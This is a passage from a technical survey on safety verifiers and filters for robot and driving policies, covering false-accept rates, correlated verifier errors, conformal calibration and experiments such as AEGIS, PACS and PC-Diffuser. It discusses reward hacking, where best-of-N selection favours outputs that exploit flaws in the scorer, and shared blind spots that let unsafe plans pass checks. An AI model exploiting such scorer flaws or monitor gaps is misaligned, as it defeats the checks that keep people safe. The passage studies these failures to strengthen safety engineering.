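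*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds the effect of false accepts by comparing a real verifier with one that accepts just as many correct outputs but no wrong ones. Over N attempts, false accepts lower the success rate by at most N times the average false-accept rate. If that rate is 1%, the reduction over five attempts is at most five percentage points. The paper also warns that asking the verifier about the same candidate again doesn't give an independent second opinion.

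These limits don't apply to a proof checker for mathematics, because its m is zero, so whatever it accepts is correct. Its false rejects only waste computing time, unless it rejects every correct proof.

### Choosing the highest score

Taking the highest-scoring of N candidates, a method called best-of-N, can be much riskier than taking the first one that passes. Suppose again that p = 20% and m = 1%, so that 0.2% of candidates are unsafe plans that the verifier passes. Suppose also that these plans score higher than any safe plan, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in the scoring network. The system then picks an unsafe plan whenever the batch contains at least one of these plans, which has a probability of 1 − 0.998^N. That is 2% for ten candidates, 18% for 100 and 86% for 1,000.

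If the misjudged plans instead scored just above the threshold and below nearly all safe plans, choosing the top-scoring plan would reduce the risk. The effect therefore depends on the verifier's errors among the plans it scores highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that best-of-N picks the output with the highest score, while the usual measures of a scorer's quality average over ordinary outputs that best-of-N never selects.

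*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can respond to stronger selection. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper calls a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking". *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for ordinary best-of-N with language models, but found that results kept improving as N grew with a more pessimistic scoring rule.

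The problem also affects robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as the number of candidates, N, grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overly optimistic scores. With 75 candidates, a softer rule that picks high-scoring actions more often but not always helped modestly. No single degree of softness was best for both performance measures under every type of scoring error.

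A simpler remedy is to use the score only as a threshold and pick at random among the candidates that pass. The unsafe share then stays at the value in the formula. This would no longer hold if the system picked the fastest accepted plan, because a plan that goes close to a person may well be faster than a safe one.

### Two verifiers with shared mistakes

Another way to reduce false accepts is to require two verifiers to approve each output. If each misses 1% of unsafe outputs and their misses are independent, both miss the same output only 0.01% of the time. If the misses have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

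m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. With ρ = 0.3, this comes to about 0.31%, or 31 times the independent figure. The second verifier then catches about 69% of what the first one misses, instead of 99%. To get back to 0.01% at the same correlation, each verifier would have to miss only about one unsafe output in 3,000.

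For the generator with p = 80%, a single verifier left an unsafe share of 4.3%. Two independent verifiers would reduce this to about 0.05%, but with correlated misses it would be about 1.5%. (Both figures assume that the verifiers reject safe outputs independently, so that 81% of those pass.)

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all versions run together, and the majority answer is used. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the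 experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

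Knight and Leveson tested one small application and showed that reliability can be lower than the independence model predicts. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Some of its proponents criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Their 48 accepted programs came from five agent systems and were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical error. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, they computed the circle that passes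 through all three, which can be larger. This error appeared in all three languages.

Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, so voting did little against the shared error.

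### Correlated errors between AI models

Measurements on language models show similar dependence between errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

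Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. A verifier that shares errors with the generator therefore has a higher m on that generator's unsafe outputs than on unsafe outputs from other sources, so engineers need to measure m on the generator they plan to use.

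In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of effective votes from k judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives about 2.2 for this panel and at most 2.6 for a panel of any size with that correlation. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

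Choosing models from different families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They tested 15 models on true and false claims and read each model's verdict by applying a simple classifier to its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that rate was slightly higher across families. The classifiers produced fewer shared errors than the models' own yes-or-no answers, almost entirely because they were more accurate.

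Under the joint-miss formula, the verifiers' accuracy matters more than the correlation between their misses. If two verifiers each miss 1%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both miss from 0.37% to 0.27%. Halving both miss rates at the original correlation reduces it to 0.18%.

For larger groups, correlations between pairs can underestimate how often all the members fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics and programming tasks, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. No voting or selection scheme can succeed on a task that every model fails. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed together.

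Shared failures are also more common on unusual inputs, where a safety check matters most. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), the failures of programs from 12 models overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, than on ordinary inputs. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of fully solved problems from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved about a quarter of the expected gain, and varying the prompts made almost no difference.

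Engineers can detect some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is less than another and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. The rate at which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. The check can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and classifiers trained on both claims of each pair often made errors of this kind.

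These results suggest that a separately trained verifier is worth adding, but its benefit is closer to a factor of three than a factor of 100. This is only a rough guide for robots, because none of these studies tested verifiers of physical actions, and most of the models had error rates far above 1%. A radar or a geometric distance calculation may catch errors that two camera-based networks share, but how often it misses the same unsafe plans as the other verifier still needs measuring. Showing that two verifiers jointly miss at most 0.01% of unsafe plans takes about 30,000 unsafe test plans without a joint miss.

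### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn a learned score into a verifier with a known limit on m. Suppose a network gives each plan a safety score, and the verifier accepts plans that score above a threshold. An engineer collects 99 unsafe plans that were not used in training, sorts them from lowest to highest score, and sets the threshold at the 95th score. The score of a new unsafe plan from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between and after those 99 scores. Five of these positions are above the threshold, so the probability that the verifier accepts the new plan is at most 5%.

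The limit holds for any network, but meeting it with a poor network may require rejecting most safe plans. For a limit of 1%, the engineer would set the threshold at the highest of the 99 scores. A limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999 unsafe plans, because no finite threshold satisfies the theorem with fewer.

The condition that old and new cases come from the same source is formally called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases must be equally probable. A new version of the generator, a new building or a change of season can violate it. Plans made a tenth of a second apart also violate it, because 99 of them may come from only one or two scenes. The same condition applies to failure detectors calibrated on robot runs.

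Like the bound based on total variation distance, the limit applies to an average. The verifier could miss 1% of the common kinds of unsafe plans and 41% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total, and still meet a limit of 5%. The theorem also averages over possible calibration sets, so the true miss rate for a particular set can exceed 5%. It varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points for a set of 99 plans, and about 0.2 points for 9,999.

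### Certifying a learned safety filter

A filter also complicates calibration because its interventions change which states the machine visits. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) addresses this in two stages. The test case is a simulated car that has to overtake another on a road with oncoming traffic. The original controller drives ahead and ignores the other vehicles. A learned function estimates the safety margin that a backup policy could maintain from each state, and the filter switches to this policy when the estimate is too low.

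The first stage uses conformal prediction to correct the estimate. Tabbara and colleagues took 10,000 states, each from a different run, and compared the estimated margin with the margin the backup policy achieved. They chose an allowance that covered the overestimate in 94% of cases and subtracted it from all later estimates. But the allowance makes the filter switch earlier, which leads the car into states that the calibration runs didn't represent. They acknowledge that this can violate exchangeability.

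The second stage therefore tests the finished system. The researchers run it from N random starting states and count the runs with a violation, k. Their theorem shows that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. With no violations in 1,000 runs, the parameters are 1,000 and 1, and the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

The proof sets the conformal error rate after counting the violations, although the conformal theorem requires it to be fixed beforehand. The 95% limit is still valid because it equals the standard Clopper–Pearson limit for independent trials. When there are no failures, this is the earlier figure of roughly 3/N. The limit holds for any controller and any kind of filter, so the certificate depends only on the completed runs, not on the filter's design.

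Tabbara and colleagues also combined five learned functions trained the same way from different random starting values. The violation rates below are from 50 trials of each setup.

| Setup | Violations |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46% |
| Worst single filter | 22% |
| Average single filter | 8% |
| Ensemble of five | 4% |
| Best single filter | 2% |

The paper describes the ensemble as matching the best single filter, but the measured failure rates are 4% for the ensemble and 2% for the filter. This difference of one run in 50 is too small to show which is better. By the paper's theorem, two violations in 50 runs establish only that the ensemble's failure rate is below about 12%. The ensemble's main benefit is that engineers don't have to know in advance which filter is the bad one.

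This ensemble lets the original controller act if any one of the five filters approves, rather than requiring two verifiers to agree, so a single false accept is enough to let a dangerous action through. If each filter independently missed 1% of dangerous actions, the ensemble would miss 4.9%. Requiring all five to approve would reduce these misses but trigger the backup policy more often, which has its own risks. The filter with the largest allowance performed worst, and the researchers suspect that it switched to its backup policy so early that the policy faced states unlike those in its training.

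The second stage removes the mismatch between calibration and use, but only for the conditions in the simulator. The other two vehicles in the simulator keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so a certificate from these runs doesn't cover a driver who brakes suddenly.

### What testing cannot establish

An upper bound of 0.3% per run on the failure rate is far too loose for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the usual requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Even if each of the 1,000 clean runs had lasted a full mission, the bound would be 30,000 to three million times too high.

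For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. With ten copies under test, engineers would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to record how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend. For one program that fit such a trend well, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 17 bugs to reach this reliability. Removing the last one would take 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed.

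The second shortcut is to combine several moderately reliable programs. If three versions each fail once in a million executions and fail independently, a majority vote fails about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, this gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

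Tests cannot establish independence at this level either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as they would be under independence. Even so, a 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance of revealing one. Although experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that versions fail together too often, they can't show that joint failures are rare enough for an aircraft.

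Suppose a generator makes one unsafe plan in 10,000 and the verifier misses 1% of them, so that one plan in a million is unsafe and accepted. Confirming that rate directly takes about three million plans with no unsafe plan accepted. Measuring the verifier separately takes about as many, because showing that it misses fewer than 1% of unsafe plans requires 300 unsafe plans without a miss, and the generator has to produce about three million plans to supply them. Engineers can save time by creating unsafe plans artificially, but the verifier may recognise these more easily than the generator's own mistakes.

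Simulation makes very large numbers of trials practical. A thousand computers, each running a simulator at 1,000 times real speed, could complete three billion hours of operation in about four months. If no failures occurred in those hours, the bound on the failure rate would reach one in a billion per hour, but only for the simulated machine. If the simulator overestimated the strength of the brakes, all three billion hours would contain that error.

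## Experiments with model-based filters around robot and driving policies

The proof that a safety filter works depends on assumptions, and only experiments can show how often those assumptions fail. Since 2025, several research groups have added filters based on explicit geometry and dynamics to generative robot and driving policies and counted the remaining collisions. The filters usually prevented most collisions but not all, and robots that stopped colliding often failed to finish their tasks.

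### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

The original LIBERO tasks hardly test collision avoidance, because few objects stand in the arm's way. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added obstacles to 16 of them to create the SafeLIBERO benchmark. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. The resulting 32 scenarios each have 50 random arrangements, which gives 1,600 episodes. The main policy in the tests is π0.5, a vision-language-action model that generates its actions by flow matching.

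The filter, AEGIS, first finds the obstacle. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture of the scene, and picks out the one object most likely to get in the way. A second network draws a box around that object, and depth cameras turn the contents of the box into a 3D point cloud. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. Another ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, represents the gripper.

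To compute the barrier function h, the program places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the gap between the plane and the obstacle's ellipsoid. A positive gap means the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The program then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −10h. This lets a 5 cm gap shrink at up to 50 cm per second, and a 1 cm gap at up to 10 cm per second. AEGIS updates its command 20 times a second, so each step can close at most about half the gap.

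Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if it starts in a safe position, the system has picked the right object, and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The theorem covers only the gripper and one obstacle, not the rest of the arm or anything the gripper is carrying.

The first tests allowed the gripper to move in any direction but not to rotate. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. When the gripper could also rotate, the collision-free share rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task success can rise along with safety because the unfiltered policy often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target. The filter takes about a third of a millisecond per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

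The paper doesn't report how many episodes were both successful and collision-free. Since 77.9% were collision-free and 68.1% were successful, the share could be from 46% to 68%. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) ran the public AEGIS code with rotation enabled and a different model to name the obstacle. They found that 69.3% of episodes were collision-free, which closely matches the original result, but only 49.8% were both collision-free and successful, a measure known in the field as safe success. The unfiltered policy had a safe success rate of 15.1%.

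### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception rather than to the control method. The system may identify the wrong obstacle or misjudge the position of the right one. It may also discard too many points, which leaves the ellipsoid smaller than the obstacle and violates an assumption of the theorem. They add that even without a perception error, an unprotected part of the arm can strike an obstacle that the gripper has avoided.

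Agarwal and Raghunathan's own filter builds on AEGIS and allows these causes to be measured separately. It can protect the gripper alone, or cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. It can work from camera images or the simulator's exact geometry. Without a filter, 83.4% of SafeLIBERO episodes had a collision. With a filter, the rates were as follows.

| Obstacle geometry | Gripper protected | Gripper, wrist and forearm protected |
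|---|---|---|
| From cameras | 31.3% | 25.2% |
| Exact | 21.9% | 14.4% |

Exact geometry and wider coverage both help, but together they remove only about half of the collisions that the camera-based gripper filter leaves. Some of the remaining collisions probably come from a mismatch between the filter's predictions and the arm's controller. The filter predicts how the forearm will move when the gripper follows a command, but the arm has more joints than it needs to follow that command, and the controller may move them differently. No ellipsoid covers the elbow or upper arm. When the quadratic program has no solution, the software executes the policy's original action, so the filter provides no protection when the constraint is hardest to meet. Agarwal and Raghunathan point out these gaps and treat the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

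*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it holds, since that object can also hit things. The program divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation in the free space. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive elsewhere, so it can serve as a barrier function. The filter applies this function to points spread over the arm and the held object. When the researchers supplied the correct obstacle labels, 91.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes were collision-free, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS in the same test. Without the points on the held object, the figure was 76.7%, so most of the improvement came from protecting that object.

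Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why some collisions remained even with noiseless perception. The cameras can't detect an obstacle that is never in view, and a held object can slip in the gripper after the program has recorded its position. The simulator also computes contacts from simplified shapes that sometimes extend beyond the visible ones. Touching one of these invisible edges can stop the arm from following its commands, which violates another assumption of the proof.

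The definition of a collision matters more as filters improve. The original benchmark code records a collision whenever an obstacle moves more than a millimetre (summed over three axes), whatever pushed it. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with moving obstacles, the arm had touched the obstacle in 82% of flagged episodes without the filter, but only 48% with it. When Wilkinson and colleagues discarded contacts in which the visible shapes never met, 89% of the unfiltered policy's collisions remained, compared with 41% of those with their own filter. The millimetre rule therefore probably overstates how often a filtered arm hits something, although correcting for this would not bring the rate to zero.

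Moving obstacles add another source of error because the filter's measurement of their position goes out of date. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested obstacles that moved up to 30 cm at 5 cm per second. When an obstacle moved the full 30 cm and the filter kept using its original position, 30.3% of episodes had a collision. Tracking the obstacle with a camera reduced this to 22.4%, and giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and true motion reduced it to 18.4%. On a small physical arm, with a person carrying the obstacle across its path, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 filtered episodes and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. The filter clearly helped, but with so few episodes, the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

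### Correcting the actions during sampling

AEGIS corrects each action just before the arm carries it out, so it can't start a detour early. In July 2026, English, Zheng and Ewetz moved the correction into the sampling process (*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*). The robot policy π0.5 generates a chunk of ten actions in ten sampling steps. After each step, the program adds up the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper will be after each action. It then computes the gripper's predicted clearance from the obstacle, minus a one-centimetre margin.

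Each clearance must be at least 10% of the one before. A gripper with 10 cm to spare may therefore use 9 cm in one action, but it may not enter the margin. If a prediction breaks this rule, a solver looks for the smallest change to the ten velocities that satisfies it. The network then continues from the corrected chunk, so later sampling steps can adapt the rest of the motion to the correction.

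With this method, 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes were collision-free and 81.6% were successful. English and colleagues compare these figures with the 77.9% and 68.1% that Hu and colleagues reported for AEGIS without rotation. But AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras, while the new method took the obstacle's position from the simulator. Even with exact positions, the new method had collisions in 17.2% of episodes. Agarwal and Raghunathan's gripper-only filter with exact geometry had collisions in a similar share, 21.9%.

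This method uses the exact positions of obstacles but approximates their shapes as spheres. In one scenario, only 46% of episodes were collision-free, compared with 78% for AEGIS, and the researchers suspect that the simplified shapes led the method to underestimate the clearance needed. The method also leaves the wrist and forearm unprotected. In another scenario, where the obstacle forced the arm into an unusual posture, the success rate was 70%, compared with 88% for AEGIS.

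The time limits also seem to have differed. Hu and colleagues stopped episodes after 300 steps in three of the four task groups, but English and colleagues report a mean length of 484 steps for one scenario in these groups. Extra time gives a policy more chances to finish. In the Spatial group, where the two methods took about equally long, their results were close. Constrained sampling had 76.5% collision-free episodes and 76.8% success, while AEGIS had 75.5% and 73.3%.

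The biggest gain came on the Long tasks, which consist of several subtasks in sequence. The new method succeeded on 76.8% of them, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. AEGIS had a limit of 550 steps on these tasks. With that limit, the 72% of harder Long episodes that succeeded with the new method would have had to average about 531 steps, so its limit was probably higher. The results are consistent with the idea that correcting a chunk during sampling disturbs the policy less, but a fair test would need both methods to use the same perception and time limit.

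### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

A policy trained by imitation has examples only of situations that its human demonstrators encountered. Suppose the gripper stays 10 cm above the table in every demonstration of reaching for a cup, and the filter lifts it to 30 cm to clear a bottle. The filter has now caused a distribution shift. The camera images and joint angles differ from anything in the training data, so the policy's next actions may be poor. If those actions would move the gripper back toward the bottle, the filter pushes it away again, and each correction can take it further from the demonstrations. The safety proof still holds, but the robot may never finish the task.

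Hu and colleagues observed this with AEGIS. Some robots avoided the obstacle, ended up higher than usual and then behaved erratically. On Long tasks with rotation, the filter raised the collision-free share from 16.5% to 59.8%, but success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The drop in success fits the explanation, since long tasks give the filter more occasions to intervene.

Broader protection often leads to more episodes that avoid a collision but don't complete the task. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, these rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% when the filter covered the wrist and forearm. VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but its safe-success rate was about the same, at 52.1% compared with 54.4%. On tasks with varying target objects, 94.2% of episodes with VLPSA were collision-free, but success fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0%. Safe success on those tasks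 still nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 38.2%, because many of the unfiltered successes had involved a collision.

Some of these failures have causes other than unfamiliar states. Wilkinson and colleagues describe robots that kept trying to pick up an object the filter blocked them from touching, and others that needed a long detour when the policy planned only a short way ahead. These failures resemble that of the robot that stands still behind a round obstacle. None of the SafeLIBERO tests measures how many failures come from each cause.

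### Braking along the planned path

If leaving the demonstrated path causes the trouble, a filter could keep the robot on that path and change only its speed. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) does this with path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS. PACS turns each chunk of actions into a smooth path with a speed at every point. It is a predictive filter whose stored manoeuvre is a stop along this path. Up to a thousand times a second, it compares the reachable sets of the robot and of any nearby person, given limits on the person's speed and on measurement errors.

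Pausing the robot could also put the policy in an unfamiliar situation. To prevent this, the researchers gave the physical robot's policies camera images and joint angles but no speeds. The policy then cannot distinguish a stopped arm from a moving one in the same position, so it can resume moving the arm once the person has moved away.

Römer and colleagues tested three tasks on a physical robot arm, with 30 runs for each combination of task and policy. In the first task, the robot sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, and the rule allowed contact only if the arm had stopped. In the second, the robot took a block from a moving hand, and in the third, it put a fork into a mouth. The rule for both tasks limited the energy of an impact. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth instead of a person.

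| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA (a vision-language-action model) | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

The filter had almost no effect on success, and the researchers measured no violations in the 120 filtered runs, while every unfiltered run had at least one. If the runs were independent, this would put the violation rate below about 2.5% per run with 95% confidence. But the rule counts a violation when the calculated regions for the robot and the person overlap and the robot has too much energy. PACS uses the same kind of calculation to decide when to brake, so the result shows that the filter enforced its rule in real time but is weaker evidence that the assumed limits on human speed and sensor error were right.

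On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a filter based on control barrier functions, which moves the arm away from the person. The success rate was 43% with this filter, compared with 80% with PACS. They plotted the gripper's positions over the training data and found that the barrier filter had often pushed the gripper into regions that the demonstrations never visited, from which the policy struggled to recover. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a filter can push a policy outside its training data.

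The difference was even larger in simulation. Over three tasks with a ball moving across the table, PACS averaged about 70% success, the same as its own motion software with the filter switched off, while the barrier filter averaged 4%. That low figure is probably due more to the implementation than to barrier filters in general, since the barrier filter did much better on the real arm. The PACS motion software lowered success even with the filter off, as a standard controller without it reached 91%. The researchers think this gap comes mostly from small errors in converting gripper motions to joint motions.

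Braking works well when the obstacle is a person who will soon move away. It doesn't help when a bottle stands permanently in the arm's path, as in the second version of each SafeLIBERO task, because the robot would stop in front of it and wait. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### PC-Diffuser in simulated traffic

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies a similar idea to driving. Its base planner is a diffusion model that generates a path for the car and predicts how nearby vehicles will move. At every sampling step, the program simulates a car with realistic steering as it follows the current estimate of the finished plan. A barrier function based on the distance between vehicles then limits the car's speed while leaving the steering unchanged. The corrected plan goes back into the sampling process.

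They tested the method on nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded traffic with simulated drivers who react to the car. From one standard set of scenarios they selected all 68 in which the base planner collided, about 7% of the total. PC-Diffuser reduced the collision rate on this selection from 100% to 10.29%, or 7 of 68. Guidance reduced it only to 74%, three versions of SafeDiffuser to between 79% and 89%, and a planner that applied barrier conditions over a short horizon to 79%. (The percentages for these other methods fit a set of 70 scenarios, not 68, but the gap is far too large for this to matter.)

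The starting collision rate was 100% because of how the scenarios were selected, so the drop does not mean that PC-Diffuser removed 90% of the collisions in ordinary driving. The selection also leaves out the other 93% of scenarios, where the filter could cause new collisions. For the full set, Ku and Lyu report that nuPlan's overall driving score, which drops to zero when the car causes a serious collision, rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The average score in the selected scenarios rose from 0 to 0.59, which accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.05 increase. The filter therefore did not lower the average score in the remaining scenarios, though a few new collisions could still have occurred there.

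The researchers removed parts of the method to see what contributed. With a single correction at the end of sampling, the collision rate was 16.9%. It was 21.3% when they replaced the simulated car with a simpler calculation that ignored how a real car steers. Even these versions did far better than the other methods, and all of them kept the car on its planned path.

Ku and Lyu prove that an acceptable speed always exists, because stopping always satisfies the barrier condition. But their formula for the change in distance includes only the protected car's own motion, and they assume the program can choose any speed at each step. A real car needs room to brake, and another vehicle can hit it after it has stopped. Most of the remaining collisions happened at intersections, where simulated cars came from several directions and trapped the protected car. Ku and Lyu blame the simple behaviour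 of the simulated drivers. That may be right, but the theorem wouldn't cover such a collision with human drivers either.

### Success rates that hide collisions

A policy can hit things while completing its task, and the usual success rate still counts this as a success. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which adds moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO, therefore uses safe success as its main measure. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a separate benchmark of physical and semantic hazards, finds a clear gap between completing tasks and meeting strict safety rules. More varied training data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

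The problem also affects robots that move through buildings. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published systems that follow written directions through simulated homes. Depending on the system, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact with an obstacle, and the system with the highest success rate also had the highest share of successes with contact. Contact here means that the simulator shortened a forward step that would have left the walkable area, so the figures don't measure force or damage.

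These simulators normally let a robot slide along a wall after contact, which a real robot often can't do. Switching sliding off lowered success by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points, with the largest drop from 67.5% to 31.4%. Few papers in the field report which setting they used. Some software detects contact by checking whether the robot has stopped moving. With sliding on, this check missed contact in about 78% to 88% of the affected runs.

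Pham and colleagues then looked for signals that could predict contact within the next three actions. They scored each signal on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Signals based on the policies' own scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.67, while distances measured by depth cameras reached 0.76 to 0.83. Ranking the policies' options wouldn't have helped much, because only 0.4% to 4% of risky decisions had a safe alternative with a similar score.

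They therefore built a simple filter that ignores the policy's scores. It blocks a forward step if the depth cameras show that the step would leave less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the robot got stuck on an earlier step from the same position. It then turns the robot towards a clear direction, moves it one step and returns control to the policy. With sliding turned off, the filter removed 62% to 98% of the steps with contact in five systems and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Most of the gain came from freeing robots that would otherwise have kept pushing against the same obstacle.

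The filter has no formal guarantee, and it deliberately lets some risky steps through so that the robot doesn't get trapped. Perception was still its main limit. For one system, the share of runs that reached the goal without contact rose from 29.1% to 39.2% with the filter, and to 61.3% when the researchers also replaced the depth measurements with the simulator's own map. Accurate geometry helped much more here than it did with robot arms, probably because the task is simpler. The simulator treats the robot as an upright cylinder that can turn on the spot without touching anything, so the filter only has to check forward steps.

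## Experiments with learned verifiers and learned filters

AEGIS and similar filters compute distances, so they suit rules such as keeping a robot arm away from a person or a bottle. But many accidents have little to do with distance. For example, whether a robot spills an open bag depends on how the bag folds and how its contents shift, and nobody knows how to write a usable inequality for that. People can recognise a spill in a photograph immediately, and a neural network can learn to do the same from labelled examples. Without a learned check, rules of this kind would often have no practical automatic check.

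Formal filters that work from camera images still use learned components. AEGIS, for example, relies on neural networks to find the obstacle. In the experiments below, the safety judgment also comes from a neural network.

### How a latent safety filter works

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a latent safety filter by applying reachability analysis to a neural network's predictions.

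1. An encoder network compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state.
2. A dynamics network f predicts the next latent state from z and a proposed action a. Together with the encoder, it forms a learned world model, which engineers train on recordings of the robot.
3. A failure classifier ℓ(z) gives a negative score if z looks like a failure, such as a spilled bag, and a positive score otherwise. It learns from labelled recordings.
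4. A value function V(z) estimates the lowest classifier score that the robot will reach from z if it does its best to avoid failure. A fallback policy learns to choose the actions that achieve this.
5. The filter predicts where the proposed action leads and computes V there. If V is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

The value function satisfies

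V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(f(z, a))},

where the maximum is over all available actions. If V is negative, every course of action ends in failure, so the states with V ≥ 0 play the role of an invariant set. Suppose a robot carrying a tray of glasses has a classifier score of 0.6. If it slows down, the score never falls below 0.3. If it speeds up, the score will drop to −0.2 even with the best recovery afterwards. The filter therefore overrides a command to speed up.

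The value function and the fallback policy learn entirely from the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to drop thousands of glasses. The training program normally uses a discounted version of the equation, because repeated updates then converge to a single solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ·min{ℓ(z), max V(f(z, a))},

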